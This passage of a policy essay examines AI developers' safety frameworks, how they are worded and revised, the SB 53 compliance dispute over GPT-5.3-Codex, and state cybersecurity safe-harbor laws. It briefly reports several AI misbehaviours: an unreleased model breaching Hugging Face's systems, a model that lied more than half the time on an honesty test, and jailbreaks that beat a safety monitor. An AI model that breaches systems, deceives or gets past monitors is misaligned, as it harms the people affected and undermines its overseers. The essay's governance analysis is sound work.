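Some kinds of vagueness protect a developer better than others, especially if it has to prove that it followed its framework. If it promises "robust" testing, it could have to argue over what "robust" means. A careful lawyer would probably avoid such terms and reserve discretion instead, by promising tests only where the developer considers them appropriate.

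A developer may also have honest reasons for flexible wording. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the latest version of Anthropic's safety framework, defends its looser language in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, because AI changes quickly and a promise can commit a company to something that no longer helps. He adds that staff who find a required measure unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. He has an obvious interest in defending his own work, but the problem he describes is real. Readers will often be unable to tell whether a developer made a clause flexible in order to respond to new evidence or to do less.

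### Freedom to amend

Suppose the developer publishes a standard of three units of care in January, takes only one, and lowers the standard to one on the day before release. If immunity depends only on the text in force at release, the developer qualifies by spending $10 million. The amendment saves $20 million, so only a larger loss of reputation or business would deter the developer. The stricter text may also have earned it some goodwill at no cost before the change.

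Disclosure rules like those in SB 53 make it more embarrassing for a developer to weaken its framework before releasing a model. But the developer has thirty days to publish and justify the change, so it could release the model first, and the law does not require the justification to be good.

Developers often change their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the latest version dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. The commitment was always weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, and Williams and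 Freund now view the update more favorably than they did at first. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Strict promises can discourage a developer from declaring that it has crossed a capability threshold, a drawback that the calculation leaves out. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the change, since crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky likewise describes pressure that distorted the company's risk assessments. That pressure arose with no immunity at stake. A shield would add to it, because a developer that declared a threshold crossed without having the promised safeguards would also lose its defense in court.

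Banning amendments would be a poor answer. If each unit of care turns out to cost $20 million instead of $10 million, the best level of care falls from three units to two, and holding the developer to three would raise the total cost from $65 million to $72.5 million. But a developer that can amend freely and faces no floor has no reason to stop at two. One compromise would be to apply a looser framework only to models whose training starts after it is published. The developer could then correct a mistake but could not rewrite the standard for a model that had already failed it.

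### Fines for breaking one's own framework

A fine for breaking a framework also encourages a developer to write a weaker one, even if the law offers no shield. If a developer faces full liability and also a fine of up to $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, it still takes three units of care. It would risk the fine by writing a standard of four, whereas a standard of two would avoid that risk and leave a margin in case some of its testing goes wrong.

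The fine is large enough to influence what a developer writes in its framework but too small to make the developer take more care, since a unit of care costs ten times as much as the fine. A cautious drafter also has reason to promise less because it is unclear what counts as one violation.

Weak drafting does less damage here than under a shield, because the developer still pays for any harm and so still has a reason to take care. But the public loses information, since the framework describes less than the developer actually does, and an enforcement agency has fewer promises to hold the developer to.

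A much larger fine would not solve the problem on its own. If the fine were $50 million, the developer would keep any three-unit promise it had made, but it would have an even stronger reason not to make one. Large penalties for breaking a framework are most useful when the developer cannot avoid them by writing a weaker one.

### What could keep a framework strict

Developers care about more than lawsuits, and a strict framework may bring them other benefits. If there is no content floor, those benefits must be worth at least $30 million to justify a three-unit promise, because keeping it costs that much more than keeping an empty one. If the recklessness exclusion already requires one unit, the benefits must be worth at least $20 million.

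Customers could supply much of that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that assessing frameworks can help investors judge their exposure to AI risks, and help companies that build products on a model judge the liabilities they might inherit. A single bank would be enough if it insisted on a strict framework before signing a contract worth $30 million in profit to the developer. But the bank would have to read the frameworks closely enough to tell whether a long one is also strict.

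Reputation and staff matter too. Karnofsky says one original purpose of frameworks was to make it embarrassing for a company to miss a standard it had itself associated with safety. He also credits Anthropic's framework with coordinating many departments, each with its own priorities, to make its models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in particular high-risk uses. He believes the company would not have made them as resistant without something like the framework. This is an insider's judgment, but it gives managers a plausible reason to want a demanding framework, since a clear goal can settle arguments between teams.

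A developer could, however, separate the document that impresses customers and staff from the one that has legal effect. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations. A good reputation for one document need not put pressure on the wording of the other, though having two does not show that the legal one is weaker. Developers would find it harder to exploit a safe harbor this way if they had to follow every safety commitment they published, but that rule might discourage voluntary commitments.

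Insurers would be a less reliable check on weak frameworks if a safe harbor reduced developers' liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that insurers could act as private regulators by auditing AI systems and refusing to cover unsafe designs, or charging prohibitive premiums for them. Cyber insurance has already moved toward policies that require particular security controls. But a developer with complete immunity has no liability to insure, and with partial immunity, an insurer would care about the developer's precautions only to the extent that some liability remained.

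For liability alone to make the developer take three units of care, at least 80 percent of the expected harm would have to remain outside the shield. If only half does, perhaps because victims can sue under other states' laws, the developer takes two units. The third would save it $6.25 million in liability and cost $10 million, so it would also have to be worth at least $3.75 million through its effect on customers, staff and reputation. Even with enough liability, the developer could take three units and promise none in its framework, because this liability rewards taking care and not promising it.

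A legislature can choose which harms a safe harbor covers. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, as one alternative to a full safe harbor, protecting developers only when property damage is below a threshold such as $500 million. The safe harbor would then cover none of the harm in this calculation, and the developer would return to three units. SB 3444 did roughly the opposite, shielding developers only from liability for the largest losses.

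### When a shield could lead to stricter writing

The best argument for a safe harbor starts from the premise that existing liability is weak. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to reduce catastrophic risks, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to put them aside. Weil, who wants more liability, accepts that bankruptcy limits what damages can achieve.

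Suppose, then, that the developer has only $300 million. Its expected liability falls to 30 percent of the expected harm.

| Units of care | Cost of care | Expected liability | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $30m | $30m |
| 1 | $10m | $15m | $25m |
| 2 | $20m | $7.5m | $27.5m |
| 3 | $30m | $3.75m | $33.75m |

Without a shield, this developer takes one unit of care, and the total cost to society is $60 million. If it is offered immunity with a floor of two units, it accepts and writes a stricter standard, because its own costs fall from $25 million to $20 million. The total cost to society falls to $45 million. Victims lose their right to compensation, but as a group they are better off, because the expected harm that nobody compensates falls from $35 million to $25 million.

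If the legislature sets the floor at three, the developer declines the safe harbor and continues to take one unit of care. If it sets no floor, the developer takes no care and the total rises to $100 million. Only a floor above one and no higher than 2.5 improves on existing liability, so the legislature would need a fair idea of the developer's costs and assets.

It would also need to consider alternatives, such as Weil's proposal for compulsory liability insurance that increases with a system's hazardous capabilities. If the developer had to insure the full $1 billion and the premium reflected its care, it would again choose three units of care, and the total would fall to $42.5 million. Because full cover may not be available for larger catastrophes, Weil also proposes heavy punitive damages when a system causes smaller harm in circumstances that could have led to a catastrophe.

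Another argument for a shield is that it may make developers more willing to write down the care they take. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce a company's liability exposure and improve its access to insurance and finance. An AI developer may doubt this if it fears that victims will use its documents against it. Suppose each unit of care it writes down adds $2 million of legal exposure. Under full liability, it takes three units of care and writes down none. Given immunity with a floor of three units, it would write down all three, but without the floor it would write down none and also stop taking care.

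Ball discusses a version of the bargain in which companies themselves, or perhaps a standards body, would set the best practices that earn a safe harbor. A company with a better idea could ignore those practices and accept liability, as the developer in the calculation does when the floor is five. That option is valuable because a fixed standard would otherwise discourage new methods. But who sets the practices matters a great deal, because a standard has no floor if each company writes its own, though it might have one if a company cannot change it alone.

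### What the calculation assumes away

Most injured people would have to sue for negligence, not under the full liability assumed above. If courts reliably treated three units as reasonable care, the developer would spend $30 million on three units and owe victims nothing. It would then gain nothing from immunity that required at least three units, and it would decline immunity that required four. Immunity with no minimum would still save it the whole $30 million, so it would still have a reason to write an empty framework, though a weaker one than under full liability.

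The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the risks, but researchers cannot say with confidence whether a new model has a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or how much a safeguard reduces that chance. It measures care on a single scale, so it leaves out the possibility that a developer could make strict promises on inexpensive topics and loose ones on expensive topics. It also assumes that the developer cares only about money, while the people who run a real company may take precautions because they don't want to hurt anyone.

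Competition is also missing, as are the companies that adapt a general model for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how these specialists interact with a general-purpose developer. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the developer builds the technology, the specialists refine it, and the two sides share the revenue under terms agreed in advance. In this model, weak standards imposed only on the specialists can reduce safety, while appropriate standards for both sides can improve safety and performance because each side can rely on the other's commitment. The effect of a minimum standard may therefore depend on who else has to meet one.

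### Enforced self-regulation

Someone could check the developer's framework before it has legal effect. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a general system of this kind. Each company would write rules suited to its own business, and a government agency would approve them or send them back if they were too lax. Citizens' groups could comment, and the agency could not approve rules below the legislature's minimum standards. An internal compliance group would carry out most inspections. If managers overruled it, its director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Breaking an approved rule would also be punishable by law.

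Separate standards for each company can work better than a uniform floor when companies differ. Suppose one developer pays $10 million for each unit of care and another pays $20 million. The best levels are three units for the first and two for the second. A common floor of three makes the second spend too much, and a common floor of two lets the first do too little, but an agency could approve a different standard for each. Braithwaite also cites work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser on mandatory standards, with a result similar to the one for a floor of five. As a standard becomes stricter, the companies that comply perform better, but others break it and risk the penalty, so overall performance can fall.

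To set the right standard, the agency has to know each developer's costs. The first developer could save $10 million by persuading the agency that its costs were as high as the second developer's.

Parts of Braithwaite's system already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, subject to federal approval. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. In another case, a federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from government-approved vehicle specifications, although the company argued that its cars' emissions remained within federal limits. The environmental regulator was less strict about oil spills. Companies wrote their own prevention plans, and the agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred,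 but a professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. SB 3444 was looser still because it didn't require even that certification.

Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would write rules to evade the spirit of the law, since their lawyers would study the wording far longer than any official could. He replied in part that businesses evade general rules too, and that simple rules written for one company may be easier to enforce than complex rules written for everyone. He thought only evidence could settle the matter.

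Braithwaite also expected companies to gain influence over the officials who approved their rules, so for some hazards, such as coal dust, he wanted national limits that no mine could negotiate. Managers who cannot openly overrule a company's compliance group can still cut its travel or reshuffle its staff. Braithwaite had seen tough compliance groups win internal arguments at pharmaceutical companies, but he did not think any set of rules could guarantee the groups' independence.

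### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied a broader category of rules, which require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but let them choose the means. Technology-based regulation instead prescribes equipment or methods, and performance-based regulation prescribes results. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation is most useful when regulators cannot easily measure results and when companies vary too much, or their technology changes too fast, for one prescribed method. Frontier AI seems to fit these conditions, because catastrophes are rare enough that a year without one is little evidence of safety, and last year's safeguards may not suit this year's models.

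In their theory, planning and implementation are separate decisions. If the government only forces companies to carry out the plans they choose to make, companies may plan less. In one example, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to earn $1 million. It also sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million. Planning would lose the company $100,000 on average, so it doesn't plan. A company that has already found the expensive measure has a reason to hide it.

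This is a more serious version of the problem with fines, because a developer that promises less may still know about a danger, whereas one that avoids planning may never find out. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the government must also require planning, or at least make it transparent. They expect companies to adopt the plans that cost them least if regulators cannot evaluate the planning. California requires developers to write a framework and follow it, but does not say how thorough the analysis behind it must be.

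The evidence from food safety is mixed. In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring meat and seafood processors to identify hazards, set limits at critical points in production and monitor them. Salmonella in meat and poultry later fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, although these comparisons do not rule out other causes. But the processors' plans for meeting the requirements were often poor. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The sample covered less than 1 percent of plants, so it may not be representative.

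A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to plan reductions but not to carry them out. About 80 percent of surveyed facilities still reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning can evidently change behavior when it uncovers ways to save money, but it is less likely to be enough for AI safeguards that are expensive and mostly protect strangers. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* found that such strategies can produce positive results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental policy.

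Regulators can approve plans in advance, keep them on file, or examine them during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for each plant, did not. The number of plans should be less of an obstacle for AI, since only twelve companies have adopted frameworks. Officials told Braithwaite that the most innovative mining plans took up to thirty person-days to approve. Even if a safety framework took five times as long, reviewing all twelve would occupy about eight people for a year.

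Finding the right eight people would be harder. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but they had the expertise to judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

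## What developers' frameworks commit them to

An outsider can check a developer against its framework only where the developer has promised something definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, examined how much twelve companies had promised. Many of their commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

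### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the decisions. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept. A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 25 percent for a sparse treatment, 50 percent for a decent one with important gaps, and up to 100 percent for an exemplary one. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency across companies.

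Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54, three times the median, so stronger promises are possible, at least on paper. But 16 of the 65 top scores went to companies outside the five leading developers, which may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

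A low score doesn't show that a company is careless. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They also gave credit for describing a process, however good or bad it was, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. The ranking depends on these choices. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI's narrow focus is an advantage for judging a safe harbor, though, because a law that protects developers for following their frameworks can hold them only to what they wrote.

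The companies' frameworks contain few measurable commitments. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1 percent of the time. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and the median for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. They did much better on procedure, with ten scoring at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. A compliance audit could therefore establish who approved a release more easily than whether the safeguards met a promised standard.

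The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced. But the gaps the Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 suggest that measurable promises are still lacking.

### How the wording leaves room

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's dangerous abilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI could break this promise only by deciding that a model needed outside testing, finding that such testing was available and feasible, and then not arranging it. Under xAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Because this wording permits a shutdown without requiring one, leaving the system running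 could hardly count as a breach.

Other promises sound firm but rest on undefined standards. OpenAI, for example, promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with a High level of dangerous capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The company applied this test in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, testers attacking one of the safeguards, an automated monitor, found six jailbreaks that worked on every test request. The card also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each.

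OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized. It reasoned that such jailbreaks would be hard to discover, and that it could use monitoring to detect and ban attackers who succeeded. That judgment may have been sound, but it is hard to think of a test result that would have proved a breach of the framework. A numerical limit would have settled whether OpenAI had complied, although OpenAI might then have chosen one that was easy to meet.

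Several developers also reserve the right to relax their safeguards because of what competitors do, so their duties can shrink without any edit to their frameworks. OpenAI may do so if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These conditions give outsiders something to check. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a competitor's similar model could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

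Developers sometimes promise only to work out the safeguards later. Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI had not decided what safeguards a model would need at Critical capability, its highest level. It therefore promised to "halt further development" until it had decided. This is one of the strictest commitments in any framework, but OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt.

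### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it "would" take several steps, which it changed to "may" in the final version that August. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify", and removed a commitment to outside testing of safeguards and thresholds for specific capabilities. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before the final version, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

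Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. The previous version of its framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one that has no numerical benchmarks, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though the old thresholds might have been badly chosen.

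The August text from xAI did set one clear numerical limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that it ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such cases, but anyone can compare the score with the limit. The precise limit made the apparent breach easy to see, but xAI could still argue about which models the limit covered.

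Google's dispute with the Midas Project was also about coverage. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the group that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, then added that it had done further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing is consistent with that inference but doesn't prove it.

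OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and published a list of changes, with reasons for many of them. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and gave AI self-improvement its own category. Meta did not revise its framework during SaferAI's assessment.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. It now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not bind itself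 while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Some parts of the new policy are no vaguer than before. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse or replace them with equally strong ones. It also defines one threshold in detail. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. But many of the plans attached to the policy's thresholds come from a roadmap whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". An outsider might be able to tell that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but would have little basis for saying that it then broke a promise. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by July 2026.

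### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

After OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken California's SB 53. The group accepted the rating but argued that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard the rating required. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* a few days after the model's release.

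The argument was over one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. The safeguards listed in one column for a model with High cyber capability include protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". That column does not limit the requirement to particular kinds of model. In the neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model might get around its internal controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

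OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. In its system card, it conceded that the wording "is ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The plain wording of the safeguards column favors Calvin's reading, but a second table in the framework gives OpenAI's some support. Under long-range autonomy, that table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capability in any tracked category. For cybersecurity, that entry would be redundant if High capability alone triggered the requirement.

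Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model passed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Federal testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. Yet it solved none of the problems in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

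OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, so it might have struggled to show compliance under the Midas Project's reading.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

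Under a safe harbor, the same ambiguity could decide a damages claim. Suppose the worm's developer had used OpenAI's wording, skipped the misalignment safeguards and claimed immunity on the grounds that it had followed its framework. If the developer had to prove that it followed the text, it would risk a court preferring Calvin's reading. If the victims had to prove a breach, they would need to persuade the court to adopt Calvin's reading, and then perhaps prove that the model had an ability the developer itself could not reliably measure.

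### Separate documents for legal compliance

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize. But Anthropic kept that policy voluntary and wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. It published the framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

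Anthropic said at the time that the law would ensure that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it abandoned its commitment to pause. It did so openly and explained why at length, but the commitment was in its voluntary policy, not in the document it had designated for SB 53. Gallagher describes the SB 53 document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, and suspects that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. SaferAI's researchers also considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive. Anthropic explains that laws define catastrophic risk in particular ways, and that it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most severe dangers.

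OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and which also serves as a public summary for the EU Code of Practice. According to its announcement, OpenAI wrote the document to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Both frameworks are public, so readers can compare them topic by topic.

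| Topic | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| A model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same description, but no halt; OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable |
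| Misaligned models with High cyber capability | Safeguards before large-scale internal use (the disputed clause) | No specific safeguard; most tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Removed in 2025 | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |
| Outside evaluation | Promised if OpenAI thinks it necessary, and where available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |

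The legal document is broader than the voluntary framework in that it covers smaller catastrophes and manipulation, probably because the laws require both. Where OpenAI had more freedom, it wrote fewer definite duties. For example, the new text omits the promise at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI skipped the same safeguard today, the attorney general would first have to show that the voluntary framework still had legal force. The statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" only weakly supports that argument.

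### Promises to the White House

Companies also broke promises that carried no legal penalty, or at least gave no public evidence of keeping them. Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

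The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These figures probably understate compliance. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security. Some signatories do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights barely applied to them. Some of the questions may have been too easy, though, because a company could satisfy a phrase such as "advance AI safety research" without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance. The study cannot show whether the companies would have behaved differently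 without the commitments.

### Stricter conduct, and the question of cause

OpenAI has also acted against its commercial interest, which shows that it does not always avoid declaring a threshold crossed. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, which meant stronger safeguards during development as well as before release (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026).

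Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The thresholds in the 2025 framework measure dangerous abilities, not alignment, so OpenAI seems to have applied a standard stricter than its published thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further requirements, including evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. The company said these requirements were slowing its releases.

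The same episode shows how little a framework's text determines what a developer does. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those events and the public attention they drew may explain the stricter rules better than any clause in the framework does.

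Fear of legal penalties is also a poor explanation for most of the vague wording. Meta's threshold, OpenAI's clause on competitors and the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind all date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The bill had been before the legislature since that January, so company lawyers could have been drafting with it in mind. But developers also had more immediate reasons to avoid firm commitments, since they were competing with one another and did not know which safeguards would work. After the law took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, but it gave competition as its reason, and the law did not require it to keep that commitment.

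The separate compliance documents are better evidence that the law influenced drafting, because both companies wrote them in response to it. They show that developers pay attention to which promises carry penalties, but not that the penalties made anyone promise less. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, and a developer may find it simplest to cover a statute's list of topics in a separate document. Neither company stood to gain immunity, which would have been a far stronger reason than SB 53's fines to promise less.

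## Cybersecurity: protection for following a named outside standard

Several American states protect companies that follow a published cybersecurity standard from some of the consequences of a data breach. A company writes its own security program, much as an AI developer writes its own framework, but the program has to match a standard that the company cannot edit. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. Later laws kept much of its structure but changed the protection a company gets for complying.

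### How Ohio's defense works

Suppose a payroll company in Ohio with 150 employees loses the records of 40,000 people, and each person loses $100 to fraud. They sue together for $4 million, alleging careless security. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives the company an affirmative defense, so the company must prove that it met the law's conditions.

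The company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that has administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and locked server rooms. SB 3444 had a similar requirement for AI developers, but Ohio also requires the program to "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST (the federal standards institute), two more detailed sets of NIST controls, the ISO 27000 family of international standards and the CIS Controls, a list of security measures from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Businesses that are subject to certain federal security laws, such as hospitals and banks, can qualify by conforming to all of those rules. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also conform to another listed framework.

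Ohio's law also requires the program to suit the company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the company's resources. A payroll company holding bank details therefore needs more protection than a florist of the same size. When a listed framework is revised, the company has one year from the revision's publication to update its program.

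If the payroll company proves all this, the $4 million claim fails. The defense covers only tort claims, such as negligence, so an employer that hired the company could still sue for breach of contract, and regulators could still act. The 40,000 employees lose the most because they probably have no contract with the company.

Ordinarily, a court can find that a respected standard required too little, as in the tugboat case, but Ohio's law prevents this for companies that qualify. The law has no exception for recklessness, though a company that knowingly ignored a serious weakness would have trouble showing that it had complied with its program.

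Even a careful company may have difficulty proving conformity. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, by the law firm Vorys, notes that many of the listed frameworks have no standard certification process. The company may therefore need expert witnesses to compare its program with the framework, and a court can seldom settle such a dispute at the start of a case. The defense is worth less to a company that must pay for a year of litigation before using it.

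### What other laws give in return

Other states' protections range from a complete defense to relief from punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Under a federal law passed in 2021, health care organizations can receive reduced penalties.

| Law | What the company gains | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A defense to tort claims over inadequate security | Contract claims and regulators |
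| Utah (2021) | Defenses to claims over inadequate security, response or notification | Claims over a known threat that it failed to fix in reasonable time |
| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Compensation for victims' losses; punitive damages if it was grossly negligent or worse |
| Iowa (2023) | A defense to tort claims | Contract claims and regulators |
| Tennessee (2024) | No class actions | Individual suits; class actions if it was grossly negligent or worse |
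| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Compensation for victims' losses |
| Federal health care law (2021) | Possible reductions in fines and other penalties | Patients' lawsuits and any remaining penalties |

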